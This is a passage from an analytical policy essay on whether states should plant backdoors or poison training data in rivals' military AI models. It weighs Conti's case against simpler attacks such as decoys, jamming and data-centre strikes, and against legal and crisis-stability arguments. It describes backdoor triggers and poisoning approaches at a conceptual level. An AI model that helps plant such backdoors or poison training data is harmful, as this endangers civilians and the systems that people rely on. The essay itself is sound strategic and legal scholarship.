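2. A state can get a backdoor into the model that its rival will actually use, probably through an insider or a supplier.
3. Doing so costs less than making the same system fail in some other way.
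4. The backdoor will survive years of updates, and the trigger will work in battle.
5. The rival won't find the backdoor first.
6. If the rival does find it, it won't be able to establish who planted it well enough to act.
7. The attacker's own forces will be ready to exploit the failure while it lasts.
8. The backdoor won't harm civilians, or make war more likely or harder to control, to a degree that outweighs the advantage.

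Conti argues for planting backdoors mainly because they are cheap, provide access and can be denied, but says almost nothing about whether a backdoor would still work years later. If retraining removes the backdoor, the attacker has wasted an operation. It would be worse if the rival found the backdoor and traced it, because the attacker would have created a grievance and perhaps lost an agent.

If the rival finds the backdoor but can't trace it, the attacker may still gain something, because the rival has to wonder whether any of its other models have backdoors too. Someone who doubts that a backdoor would ever work in battle could still support planting one for this reason. However, the rival would also learn where its defences were weak.

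### The risks Conti accepts

Conti concedes that China and Russia are developing defences, including checks on where data comes from, training that makes models harder to fool, and monitoring for odd behaviour. Conti writes that these "challenge the viability of sustained data poisoning operations", and proposes responding with insiders, gradual poisoning and backdoors, which are harder to detect. This assumes that attackers will improve faster than defenders, which is disputed.

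Another risk is that the rival may blame the United States if a poisoned weapon kills civilians, especially if the rival has found evidence of tampering. Conti recommends careful targeting, ethical oversight, triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, and information campaigns prepared in advance to shape world opinion. Narrow triggers would help prevent civilian deaths, but the information campaigns would help only with the blame, and the accusation would be true if the tampering had caused the deaths. The law is also unsettled, and the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* finds no "solid historical precedent" for covert poisoning. Conti accepts that poisoning could erode trust in AI around the world, but thinks that protecting American troops justifies it.

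Retaliation is the most serious of the risks. Conti says that adversaries are already developing the same weapon, and Chinese writing on attacking AI lists backdoor insertion. Conti considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its military and related projects rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data, and proposes building attack and defence together. This vulnerability is a good reason for the United States to protect its training data, but Conti doesn't explain why American poisoning would make Chinese poisoning any less likely.

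## The case for simpler attacks on military AI

Sceptics dispute that planting a backdoor costs less than making the same system fail some other way. A general who wants a rival's drones to miss a column of tanks could poison the drones' training data years in advance. The general could also buy inflatable tanks, jam the drones' data link or bomb the building their operators work in. Sceptics would nearly always choose one of these simpler methods.

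Their best theoretical argument comes from a scholar of cyber conflict, and it concerns secret operations in general.

### Speed, intensity and control

The argument appears in *The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 article in *International Security* by Lennart Maschmeyer, who later co-wrote *Sand in the gears*. He defines subversion as secretly getting into a system through its weak points and using it to harm its owner. Spies were doing this to institutions long before computer hacking.

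States are drawn to subversion because secrecy lowers the risk of escalation and using the victim's own systems against it saves money. But the attacker has to study the target, get in, stay hidden and learn how to make the system misbehave. Maschmeyer argues that this work limits an operation's speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of the operation until it produces an effect. Intensity combines the harm to each target with the number of targets. Control covers both the system the attacker has entered and the effects that follow.

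Improving one of these tends to weaken the other two. Hackers who rush an attack on a power grid have less time to learn its controls, so they may switch off less than they hoped or break something they didn't mean to. Hackers who release a program that copies itself can reach thousands of computers, but they can't choose where it stops.

Maschmeyer tested the idea on Ukraine, using interviews there, leaked Russian documents and forensic reports on five major Russian operations that attempted election interference, sabotage and economic disruption. Ukraine ought to be where cyber operations work best, because a leading cyber power had been attacking a much weaker neighbour for years. Maschmeyer concludes that the trade-off held even there and that the operations did little for Russia's political goals. The best-known, a self-spreading program called NotPetya, got into Ukrainian companies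 in 2017 and then wrecked computers around the world, including some in Russia.

Five operations by one attacker are a small sample. They are still better evidence than anyone has for model backdoors.

### Healey's objections and Maschmeyer's reply

Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has twice worked on cyber policy at the White House, accepts that the trade-off is real but disputes what follows from it. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) points out that the American bomber commanders who raided Germany in the Second World War also had to balance speed, scale and control. If every military operation involves the same compromise, it does not set cyber operations apart.

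In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) draws a distinction that matters a great deal for backdoors. Physics determines how much damage a bomb does, and the bomb "retains its lethality whether the victim knows it's coming or not". A hacker's access depends on a weakness in somebody else's system and stops working once the owner finds and fixes it.

Healey also wants to count secrecy as a fourth variable, since attackers choose how much of it they need. The Russian hackers who got into customers of the software company SolarWinds were slow and careful, while the Chinese hackers who broke into more than 30,000 Microsoft Exchange email servers hardly bothered to hide. Maschmeyer replies that the Exchange hackers began quietly and on a small scale. They widened the attack after a security firm had detected them, and Microsoft soon issued a fix. In his view,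 the operation fails without secrecy, so attackers can't trade it away.

Their sharpest disagreement is about scale. Healey thinks researchers pay too much attention to attacks by one hacker on one victim, when a single intrusion can reach many victims. SolarWinds gave the Russians access to 18,000 organisations, of which they exploited over a hundred. By Healey's account, the two operations that Maschmeyer found most successful, NotPetya and the attack on the satellite company Viasat, were both of this kind. Maschmeyer answers that attackers are more likely to lose control of larger operations, and that the damage is harder to connect to anything they want.

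Healey's remaining objections are about the evidence. Judging operations one at a time may miss what many of them achieve together, and the record comes from years when states held back. A government that fears for its survival might take bigger risks. Maschmeyer accepts this, but says that wanting a more intense effect doesn't make it easier to produce. Nitro Zeus, the American plan to shut down Iran's air defences, communications and power grid, never went ahead, so nobody knows how much of it would have worked. The reply concludes, as the original article did, that cyber operations suit "long-term, low-stakes competition between adversaries" better than urgent crises.

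Timothy Neslony, a retiring US Air Force officer with more than twenty years in offensive cyber operations, has since challenged the theory on different grounds. *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow — Our Thinking Is* (Neslony, 2026) argues that the trade-off describes how the United States built its cyber force and is "not a law of physics". According to Neslony, a few dozen people in a force of about 6,200 can already deliver speed, control and intensity together, because they write and adapt their own tools during an operation. Neslony wants to build their skills into automated tools and AI agents so that ordinary operators could act within thirty minutes. This is one officer's experience, mostly of hostage rescues and counterterrorism, and Neslony accepts that attacks on well-defended targets take months or years.

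Neslony's correction doesn't help the case for backdoors. If cyber forces can learn to act within half an hour, a state has less reason to plant anything years in advance. Neslony also describes the footholds the Americans already keep in rival networks as "fragile, slow to weaponize, and often unusable when the mission window arrives".

### What the trade-off means for a backdoor

Maschmeyer and Healey wrote about hacking, but a backdoor in a model fits the definition of subversion exactly, because it is a secret change to a rival's system that turns the system against its owner.

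By Maschmeyer's measure, it is extremely slow to plant a backdoor that makes a vehicle classifier label a tank as a bus when a yellow triangle is in view. Perhaps five years pass between recruiting an insider and the first time a drone mislabels a tank. This delay does little harm only if the attacker foresaw the war and the rival still uses the poisoned model, because then the delay falls in peacetime and the trigger takes effect immediately once the war begins.

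Intensity is mixed. The attack could affect a whole fleet at once, but all that happens to each drone is a wrong label.

Control is the backdoor's greatest weakness. Hackers who accept a slow operation normally gain more control, because they spend months inside the network learning how it works. An attacker who has planted a backdoor can't observe or adjust it, and so gives up speed without gaining control.

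Healey's argument about scale suggests that an attacker could do better by poisoning a public base model that many organisations build on. Maschmeyer's answer applies here too. The attacker wouldn't know whether hospitals, allies or its own contractors had built on the same model. A trigger common enough to appear across a battlefield might also appear in front of their cameras.

If Maschmeyer is right, operations of this type lose value as their goals become more important and urgent. A backdoor meant for the opening day of a war serves one of the most important and urgent goals a state can have.

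### How the Chinese military plans to attack enemy AI

Backdoors are a small part of what Chinese officers call counter-AI warfare, the concept that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have for making an opponent's AI fail. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes the concept. *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, divides the target into data, algorithms and computing power, and argues that attacking all three at once is the most reliable way to break an enemy's AI.

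Attacks on data are meant to corrupt what the enemy's model learns or sees. Troops can feed it junk data, add false examples, or change how a vehicle appears to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Coatings and emitters can give one vehicle the profile of another, including the vibration of its engine.

Attacks on algorithms exploit weak points in the model itself. An attacker studies how the model makes decisions and gives it crafted inputs and logic tricks so it wastes time on fruitless searches. PLA analysts also recommend manoeuvring in ways the enemy's model was not trained to handle and scrambling the signals that guide drone swarms.

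Attacks on computing power can be "hard-kill" or "soft-kill". Hard-kill attacks are physical or cyber strikes on data centres and the links between them. Soft-kill attacks fill the battlefield with electromagnetic noise to overload the enemy's limited computers and slow its decisions.

A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists backdoor insertion among soft-kill techniques, alongside data pollution and adversarial attacks. This shows that Chinese researchers know of the method, but not that anyone in China has tried it. A state that had tried it would be unlikely to say so in a journal.

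The PLA openly rehearses the use of decoys. In an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Blue Force fired a night barrage that seemed to wipe out the Red Force's artillery. When Blue began moving its guns to avoid return fire, the umpires stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units. The Red commander later explained that Red had scattered decoy guns and "professional stand-ins" over the range to imitate the signatures of real units and troops. The decoys fooled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and Blue revealed its positions by firing at them.

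This is a winning commander's account of a training exercise, and it doesn't separate the AI's mistakes from those of the officers using it. It does show how much decoys can achieve without any access to the opponent's model, since Red used them to make Blue waste shells and reveal its guns.

Other Chinese training follows the same pattern. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment put real and fake targets into its drills and made pilots tell them apart. PLA writers also worry that their own commanders may come to depend on AI and adopt the biases in its training data. They propose including deception in simulations and war games so that officers practise overruling bad advice.

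### What decoys, crafted inputs and jamming need

Decoys and disguises require neither spies nor knowledge of the rival's software. Chinese companies sell them, according to Defense One. JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable copies of radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and Yangzhou Spark sells camouflage nets, stealth coatings, smoke generators and radar reflectors. Public prices are scarce, but an army can order the equipment, test it against its own drones and return it if it doesn't work, which isn't possible with a backdoor in a rival's classifier.

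Decoys depend on deception, and Maschmeyer concedes to Healey that any strategy of deception faces the trilemma. But a decoy needs much less secrecy than a backdoor. Every army knows that its enemies use decoys, and it still has to work out which of the guns in front of it are real. Once an army learns which of its models has a backdoor, it can replace that model.

Crafted inputs give the sceptic a weaker argument. To find one, an attacker usually needs a copy of the model or many chances to query it, and the input has to work at odd angles and in bad light. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, studied attacks meant to hide objects from military AI. It judged many of them infeasible in the field because they required too much knowledge of the model and had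 no practical means of delivery. Older ways of hiding things were often cheaper and worked better.

Public evidence since then mostly supports RAND's view. DARPA was still as cautious in March 2025, and the deception in reports of Chinese exercises uses decoys and false signatures. The range of targets has changed, though. A doctoral researcher at Georgia Tech notes that the US military now uses language models, especially Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and operational support, including in its strikes on Iran. A study of hidden objects is little help in judging a model that reads documents, because an enemy can get text to it without painting anything.

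RAND's reasoning applies even more strongly to backdoors, which need access in peacetime as well as a means of delivery on the battlefield.

Jamming attacks the links and receivers around the model. A drone that can't send its pictures home is useless to a distant analyst, however good its classifier is. Chinese firms sell equipment for this too, including Chengdu M&S Electronics, which lists devices that generate false targets and replay hostile radar signals to confuse a receiver. Saturation produces so many signals that the computers sorting them fall behind. Neither method requires knowledge of the model's weights, and a jammer can be used again even after the enemy has located it, unless the enemy destroys it.

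A 2007 Israeli raid illustrates why planners like brute force. Israeli aircraft bombed a site in Syria without losses, and some writers credited a hack of Syria's air-defence computers. Some aviation analysts think the Israelis simply jammed the radars, according to Maschmeyer, and the role of hacking remains unclear.

Ordinary network intrusion is harder than these methods but simpler than planting a backdoor. It requires access, takes time and can fail if the defender notices. Once intruders reach the computers running a model, they can delete files, cut the data feed or shut the machines down, which fits Smith and Ingram's preference for ordinary cyber means.

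### Strikes on data centres

Some AI runs in large buildings at known addresses, and in 2026 Iran showed that cheap weapons can put such buildings out of use. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February. The next day, Iranian Shahed-136 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. The strikes started fires and cut the power, and firefighting caused further damage. A drone that came down nearby damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, but it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at it. People in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes the strikes as the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure.

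In April a second cluster of Amazon facilities in Bahrain failed, which took the company's whole Bahrain region offline. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub there with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). On 15 September Amazon announced it could not recover data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). The company said most customers had already moved their work elsewhere.

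Iran and its opponents had together struck at least five data centres in the Middle East by early August, including a bank's in Tehran, according to a CNN count cited in *美伊战事新变化* (2026), from the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网). *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) reports that attackers have also hit data centres in Russia and Ukraine.

A Shahed-136 drone costs tens of thousands of dollars by public estimates, while the Stargate data centre in the UAE is a $30 billion project. Iran threatened to destroy the data centre in the spring, but had not done so by June, when Clancy and Naugle discussed the threat in *AI Sovereignty* (2026). They point out that an attacker doesn't have to hit the building, because a data centre also depends on electricity, water and scarce chips.

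It is much less certain that the strikes hurt anyone's military AI. According to Just Security, no public information shows that the March attacks affected American, Israeli or Gulf military operations. American rules generally require cloud companies to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on Pentagon premises. Armed forces also back up their data at several sites, so losing one matters less. Because sending data to a distant data center takes time, they try to run their most time-sensitive AI near the fighting or on the weapon itself.

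Iran said it had struck the data centres to find out how they supported enemy military and intelligence work, though a drone strike is an odd way to learn that. An analyst who spoke to DefenseScoop thought the aim was political, to frighten the region and press Washington to stop its own strikes. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article carried by Egypt Independent, describes a strategy of answering military might with economic pain.

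The Gulf strikes showed that drones can close a cloud region for months and permanently destroy data. They did not show whether a similar strike would weaken an army, but it could weaken one that keeps its battle software in a commercial cloud, as some do. RUSI notes that Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, runs on a public cloud, and that Amazon hosts the Maven Smart System, which the American military uses.

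### Where the simple attacks fall short

A serious objection from supporters of backdoors is that simple attacks have to be sustained or repeated. A jammer has to keep transmitting, which lets the enemy locate and target it. Decoys have to be moved and replaced, and a strike on one data centre has to be followed by strikes on others. A backdoor in a classifier would work on every drone running that classifier, for as long as the model stays in service and the backdoor survives its updates.

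The victim also notices simple attacks at once and starts to adapt. For example, the Chinese drills teach drone pilots to tell real targets from false ones, and a Chinese study from 2024 covers how an unmanned submarine could recognise and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship. Amazon's customers adapted by restoring backups in other regions.

The sceptic can answer some of this. Visible results also help the attacker. The Red commander at Zhurihe could see Blue's guns open fire and knew that the decoys had worked, whereas a commander relying on painted triangles would get no such sign. A drone crew that adapts to decoys by checking every target by eye also loses much of the speed it wanted from the AI. Defenders can adapt to the backdoor too, because someone will notice the triangles after a few drones ignore tanks marked with them.

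The limited reach of simpler attacks is a harder objection to answer. Decoys and jammers work on systems that sense the battlefield or communicate across it. They do little to a model that plans supplies or analyses intelligence a thousand kilometres behind the front. Iran's drones hit buildings in the Gulf, but not the sites in the United States where the Pentagon keeps most of its data. A missile could reach those sites in a war between major powers, but firing one at the enemy's home territory is a far bigger step than using a decoy or jammer.

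A backdoor stays in a model wherever the army installs it. Ordinary hackers can also reach distant systems, as Volt Typhoon did, but only through a network connection. The targets for which a backdoor has no simple substitute are therefore fairly few, namely models that run far from the front on closed networks. An attacker would have to get poisoned data past the people who guard those models, and then find a way to show the model its trigger.

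## The legal and crisis-stability case for restraint

Advocates of restraint would object even to a backdoor that worked, while sceptics think backdoors are poor weapons. Some advocates argue that corrupting a rival's data in peacetime endangers civilians before the law of war applies. Others worry about how a rival would react if it discovered the tampering during a crisis.

### Before the law of war applies

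The law of armed conflict requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid attacks that would do civilians excessive harm, and take precautions before they fire. These duties begin when an armed conflict begins.

Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, thinks data poisoning is almost unregulated when it is done before a war. Writing for the Lieber Institute in January 2026, White accepts that the law works well enough during a war. If poisoned data makes a targeting system fail, the usual rules still govern how an army uses that system. A state that poisons data during a war and can expect injuries or damage to follow may be carrying out a legal "attack". But a state that wants its poison to work on the first day of a war has to spread it in peacetime, and harm that appears years later doesn't bring the earlier act under the law of war. Human rights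 law fills part of the gap, mainly where harm to civilian systems is foreseeable, but it applies only weakly to what a state does outside its own territory.

States sabotaged each other in peacetime long before AI, so White has to explain why poisoned data is different. White compares it with contaminated fuel for an armoured vehicle, which soon stops the vehicle and harms hardly any civilians. Data spreads further because armies, companies and public services share and reuse it. Once a model has learned from poisoned data, the effects can be very hard to remove, and the model may act on them with no person in between to notice.

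Hershkovitz gives some support to the worry about spread. In a 2018 study, small changes to medical data misled a model that dealt with warfarin, a blood thinner that can kill at the wrong dose. The study did not involve an attack on a real hospital. Hershkovitz also notes that analysts and AI systems now learn from the same public sources, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, so the person checking a model's answer may have read the same falsified page.

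How far this applies to a backdoor depends on where the attacker plants it. If an insider hides the yellow-triangle rule in the army's own labelled photographs, the rule has few ways to reach a civilian system. If the attacker plants it in a public base model, it could reach anyone who builds on that model.

The legal gap is also narrower for a backdoor triggered by triangles painted on tanks than for most poisoning, because the attacker has to paint the triangles after the fighting starts, and the law of war governs that act. A backdoor triggered by a date requires no wartime act.

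A backdoor that makes a model label tanks as buses raises a separate legal problem. The law of war forbids perfidy, which includes killing enemies by pretending to be a civilian, and it is unclear whether a tank crew can commit perfidy by fooling a machine. The practical danger is clearer, because drone crews who learn that tanks can show up as buses have a reason to fire at buses.

The victim's commanders would still have legal duties when this happened. *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), published in the Lieber Institute's online journal *Articles of War*, is Major Emily Bobenrieth's account of an expert panel on AI in cyber operations. The panel thought that states using such AI must protect its training data from poisoning, and that commanders must watch for signs that a system is behaving in unintended ways. It concluded that existing law applies, though complying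 with it takes more work. The panel was discussing armed conflict, so this doesn't contradict White. Together, the two accounts suggest that the officer who used the poisoned drone faces clearer rules than the state that poisoned it.

### Extending the Martens Clause

White proposes the Martens Clause as a remedy. Diplomats first put it into an 1899 treaty on land warfare at the suggestion of the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens. Under its modern wording, custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people in cases that the treaties don't cover.

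Lawyers normally treat the Martens Clause as part of the law of war, so it would not apply in peacetime. White wants to explore whether it could apply before a war starts. White sees signs that the clause can help with new technology, because its text refers to cases the treaties leave out and the International Court of Justice used it in 1996 when it considered nuclear weapons.

Lawyers could ask whether the attacking state could foresee harm to civilians, whether civilians depend on the system, and whether the state can control or reverse what it has started, instead of arguing about whether a dataset is an "object". A backdoor with a narrow military trigger does fairly well on the first two questions but badly on the third, because an attacker usually can't observe, change or withdraw a backdoor after planting it.

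White admits that lawyers disagree about whether the clause has any content of its own, and that extending it would not produce clear rules or solve problems of attribution or enforcement. Governments could cite it when they condemn peacetime poisoning, but a court seems unlikely to convict anyone under it.

### Force, intervention and sovereignty

Other parts of international law apply in peacetime too. In their 2023 chapter *"Attacking" Big Data*, the American legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen analyse whether the United States could lawfully poison the data behind China's AI development. They summarise their answer in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*.

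The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except with consent, with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to count as force. Even Stuxnet, which physically destroyed Iranian centrifuges, is disputed. Many people argue that it was a use of force, but no state has said so. Corn and Jensen do accept that some cyber sabotage could count as force. A backdoor that makes a drone ignore marked tanks seems clearly not to, while one that turns a drone against its own side would be much harder to classify.

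China's building of AI is not an armed attack, so the United States couldn't defend sabotaging Chinese models as self-defence. In most cases, building AI isn't unlawful intervention either, so Washington couldn't justify the sabotage as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's wrongdoing.

A state can also break international law without using force, by intervening in matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself. The intervention must be coercive, which Corn and Jensen think depends on what the poisoner means to achieve. Corrupting data to dictate China's choices might be coercive. On this reasoning, a dormant backdoor that nobody knows about is not coercive, but it would start to look coercive if the attacker used it as a threat. This matters for any plan to use backdoors as a deterrent.

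Sovereignty is the least settled of the three. France has said that breaking into its computer systems can violate its sovereignty even if the intrusion is neither a use of force nor a prohibited intervention. The United Kingdom has denied that sovereignty creates a separate rule for cyber operations. Corn and Jensen conclude that carefully aimed tools could poison Chinese AI without crossing any legal threshold, so they evidently don't think sovereignty alone rules it out. They say they are not recommending it.

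Defenders of sabotage compare it to espionage, which international law doesn't prohibit as such, and point to its long history. In the early 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union acquire software with hidden flaws, which they say led to a pipeline explosion. This would be a close precedent for a backdoor, because the attacker planted a fault in something the victim wanted and then waited. But the story of the explosion comes mostly from a former American official's memoir, and a former KGB officer has denied it.

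White mostly agrees with Corn and Jensen that current law leaves room for peacetime poisoning, but White considers that a defect, while Corn and Jensen treat it as a policy option. States could settle the matter if more of them declared what they consider lawful, but only 37 have published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace (Khotcholava, 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*).

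### Covert action under American law

An operation that international law permits still needs authority under domestic law. For that authority, Conti relies on Title 50 of the US Code, which defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government openly acknowledging its role. Covert action requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress.

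Conti also wants planners to follow the principles of the law of war as a matter of policy, though they don't bind anyone in peacetime. Planners would poison a model that identifies military vehicles but not one that supports civilian infrastructure, and every operation would need a concrete military advantage. This partly answers White's complaint by voluntarily applying the wartime rules in peacetime. But a future administration could drop the policy, and nobody outside the government would know whether planners had followed it.

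The rules for covert action are stricter than those for preparing the environment, but they suit operations that a president can stop. A later president who cancelled a poisoning programme couldn't remove the backdoors already in a rival's models.

American law might also not require a backdoor to undergo the legal review that new weapons receive. Under Pentagon policy, lawyers must review weapons before the armed forces acquire them, but Bobenrieth notes that the department's law of war manual accepts that some cyber capabilities are not weapons. A backdoor made with a few thousand mislabelled photographs might well not count as one.

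### The UN norm on harmful hidden functions

The nearest thing to an international rule against backdoors is one of eleven UN norms on how states should behave in cyberspace. Under the norm, reproduced in Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms*, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain and seek to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions".

Diplomats wrote the norms on hidden functions and supply-chain integrity with computer products in mind. A backdoor in a model is plainly a hidden function, and a state that plants one through a supplier damages the integrity of the supply chain. It is less clear whether a classifier that an army trains for itself counts as a product.

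States reaffirmed the norm by consensus in July 2025, in the final report of a working group open to every UN member. They also said in the report that AI systems and the data used to train them need to be secure (UN, 2025). The UN General Assembly later endorsed the report, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

The norm is voluntary and non-binding. States agreed in the report that the norms do not seek to prohibit anything "otherwise consistent with international law". If Corn and Jensen are right that a well-aimed poisoning operation is lawful, a government could plant a backdoor and deny that the norm ever applied to it. Volt Typhoon is a reason to doubt that the norms restrain states in practice. China joined the consensus on the eleven norms, one of which is meant to protect critical infrastructure from damage, but the group's hackers kept returning to American utilities.

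In the 2025 UN negotiations, Western states wanted to put the existing norms into practice and leave new ones for later, while another group wanted to keep working on new norms, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. The talks have since moved to a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which held its first full session in July 2026. Russia pressed there for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

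Two sets of talks may both leave out military AI. Delegates at the July session wanted to avoid duplicating other UN discussions on AI, according to *GM summaries* from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. One of the forum's working groups, due to meet from 7 December, will study new technology, but mainly its effects on critical infrastructure. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), also published by UNIDIR, covers what talks about military AI could learn from the cyber norms.

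### When preparation looks like spying

The second argument for restraint is about crisis stability, which is greater the less either side gains by striking first. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) studies how the discovery of an intrusion could push China and the United States towards war.

The danger begins when one state breaks into a rival's networks to prepare an attack it may never make. If a crisis begins years later, perhaps after two military aircraft collide, both sides expect spying and sabotage, so they search their networks harder and are more likely to find intruders.

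Defenders who discover an intruder have to work out why they are there. Spies and saboteurs use the same methods, and an intruder who came to copy documents can later delete them. The intruding state can't easily reassure its rival. If it explains which networks it has entered, it will lose its access, and the rival has little reason to trust a promise not to attack when the intruding state could change its mind in seconds.

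Buchanan and Cunningham describe several reasons why leaders might then choose force. They may fear that their command network will fail if they wait. They may take the intrusion as proof of hostile intentions they already suspected because of the crisis. Anger can make people take more risks. And the specialists who know that such intrusions are routine may not be present when leaders decide.

American officials have misjudged an intrusion before. In 1998, during tensions with Iraq, they found hackers in the military's logistics and communications networks, and a senior general worried about the effect on a deployment. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

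Discovering an intrusion doesn't have to lead to war. Leaders might decide that the threat is mostly bluster, or take it seriously but hold back because they would lose the war or don't care enough about the dispute. They might also already want to fight and use the intrusion as a pretext. Buchanan and Cunningham couldn't establish which is most likely, because the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both acquired serious cyber forces. They found that American officials had thought about the risk, though the Trump administration loosened the controls that Obama had imposed. Chinese military writers acknowledged that spying and attack look alike, but didn't discuss what would follow if a rival confused them. The two countries also had no crisis hotline dedicated to cyber incidents at the time.

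### What changes when the discovery is a backdoor

The mechanism fits an intruder in a training network well but fits the backdoor itself less well, because the victim could hardly mistake a backdoor for spying and would correctly conclude that somebody had prepared to fight it.

The victim would at least know about the danger, and could withdraw the classifier and use human observers until it had a clean one. But its army would be partly blind for days or weeks in the middle of a crisis, and it would wonder whether all its other models were compromised too. If it only suspected the drones, it might prefer to use them at once, while the enemy's tanks were still in their depots and had no triangles on them.

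The attacker would also be under pressure to use its backdoor before the rival found it. When Mossad feared that Hezbollah would find the explosives in its pagers, Mossad could detonate them without sending in an army. But if a backdoor is triggered when the rival's drones see a pattern painted on tanks, the attacker can only use it by sending out the tanks. If the attacker learns that the rival is auditing its models, it has to choose between losing the backdoor and starting the war.

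Fear of backdoors could make a crisis more dangerous even if no backdoor exists. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) writes that a state that believes its opponent is very skilled at hacking may conclude, without any sign of an attack, that its nuclear forces or their command and warning systems are under cyberattack. It may also blame an ordinary malfunction on hackers. Similarly, an army that worries about backdoors in its AI models could mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage.

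Acton's other concerns also apply to shared models. Malicious software meant for conventional forces could accidentally spread into nuclear systems. If a state's reconnaissance drones and its missile-warning analysts relied on the same base model, one backdoor might affect both. Under the American policy that Acton describes, Washington could consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on its warning systems. Fear could also make weapons less safe in peacetime, for example if a government removed the electronic locks on its warheads because it thought hackers might jam them.

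### Why machine learning encourages early intrusion

In a 2021 study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Wyatt Hoffman argues that AI models that defend computer networks will give states more reason to break into each other's networks before a conflict.

An attacker who wants to fool a machine-learning model has to know a specific flaw in it. Finding one is difficult when the model isn't public, so the attacker may break in during development to find or create one. Defenders have a similar incentive to break in, because no known defence protects a model against every kind of deception. They need to know which kind to expect, and the best way to find out may be to break into the attacker's network.

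Hoffman calls the forecast speculative, but the same logic applies to military classifiers. An army that suspected a backdoor in its drones could search the model for it or search the rival's files for the trigger. In the second case, the rival would find an intruder near its most secret war plans and couldn't know that the intruder's purpose was defensive. Hoffman recommends caution in offensive operations and talking to adversaries to clarify intentions.

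### Whether a secret backdoor can deter

Backdoors are poorly suited to deterring war, a benefit that might have led some strategists to accept these risks. Deterrence works when a rival knows what it would suffer. A state can display a missile without disabling it, but if it reveals a backdoor, the rival will replace the model. Acton notes that malicious software intended for later use has to remain hidden to be effective.

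The attacker could announce that it has planted backdoors without saying where. Such a claim would be easy to make even for a state that had planted none, so a sensible rival would either give it little weight or audit all its models. The attacker could make the claim credible by demonstrating one backdoor, but this would also lead the rival to audit all its models.

The Volt Typhoon hacking campaign suggests that access to a rival's networks can sometimes deter even after the rival discovers it. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made ambiguous remarks about the hacking at a meeting the previous December, which the American side took as an indirect admission and a warning over Taiwan. That warning could work because the hackers had entered many networks and could probably get back into some of them. A backdoor in a single classifier would not give its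 owner other access to fall back on after it was discovered.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is much more hopeful about sabotage. It describes a condition called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the others by building a far more capable AI, first with covert cyber attacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Since every leading state knows this, the paper argues, none should make the attempt. The possible methods it lists include poisoning data and corrupting weights.

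*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes threatening a rival's AI project to stop it before it succeeds, which is a different plan from planting a backdoor for wartime. Rivals have to know about the threat for it to work. The threat also doesn't depend on a single hidden flaw, because a data centre is a large building and remains vulnerable after someone has threatened it. Iran's strikes in the Gulf showed that data centres are vulnerable. A secret backdoor in a drone has none of these properties, so someone could accept everything in the paper and still think that planting one was a mistake.

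The theory requires a state to judge how close its rival is to a decisive advance, which it may not be able to do. It also requires the states to agree roughly on what counts as an intolerable project. If they don't, an attack that one side regards as enforcement will look to the other like the start of a war.

### Objections to restraint

One objection to restraint is that rivals may not hold back, as Conti warns. A state that refrains alone gives up an advantage and remains a target.

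Matching a rival makes sense with missiles, partly because each side's missiles deter the other from firing. A hidden backdoor can't deter anyone, for the reasons above, and planting one doesn't remove the backdoors in one's own models. A state that unilaterally holds back still gives up whatever advantage the backdoor would have given it in battle. Anyone who expects backdoors to work very well should take that loss seriously.

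A harder objection to answer is that researchers have found little connection between cyber attacks and escalation in past incidents, public surveys and simulations, as Buchanan and Cunningham acknowledge. The usual explanation is that most cyber attacks don't do enough damage to be worth a war. American survey respondents were less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Liu Yangyue, a Chinese scholar who used the same kind of data, also found that states don't always assume the worst, though Liu worried about a third party's intrusion coming to light during a military operation. Volt Typhoon fits the pattern. When the United States found what it believed to be preparation for sabotage in its water and power companies, it responded with public warnings and a court order to clean up routers.

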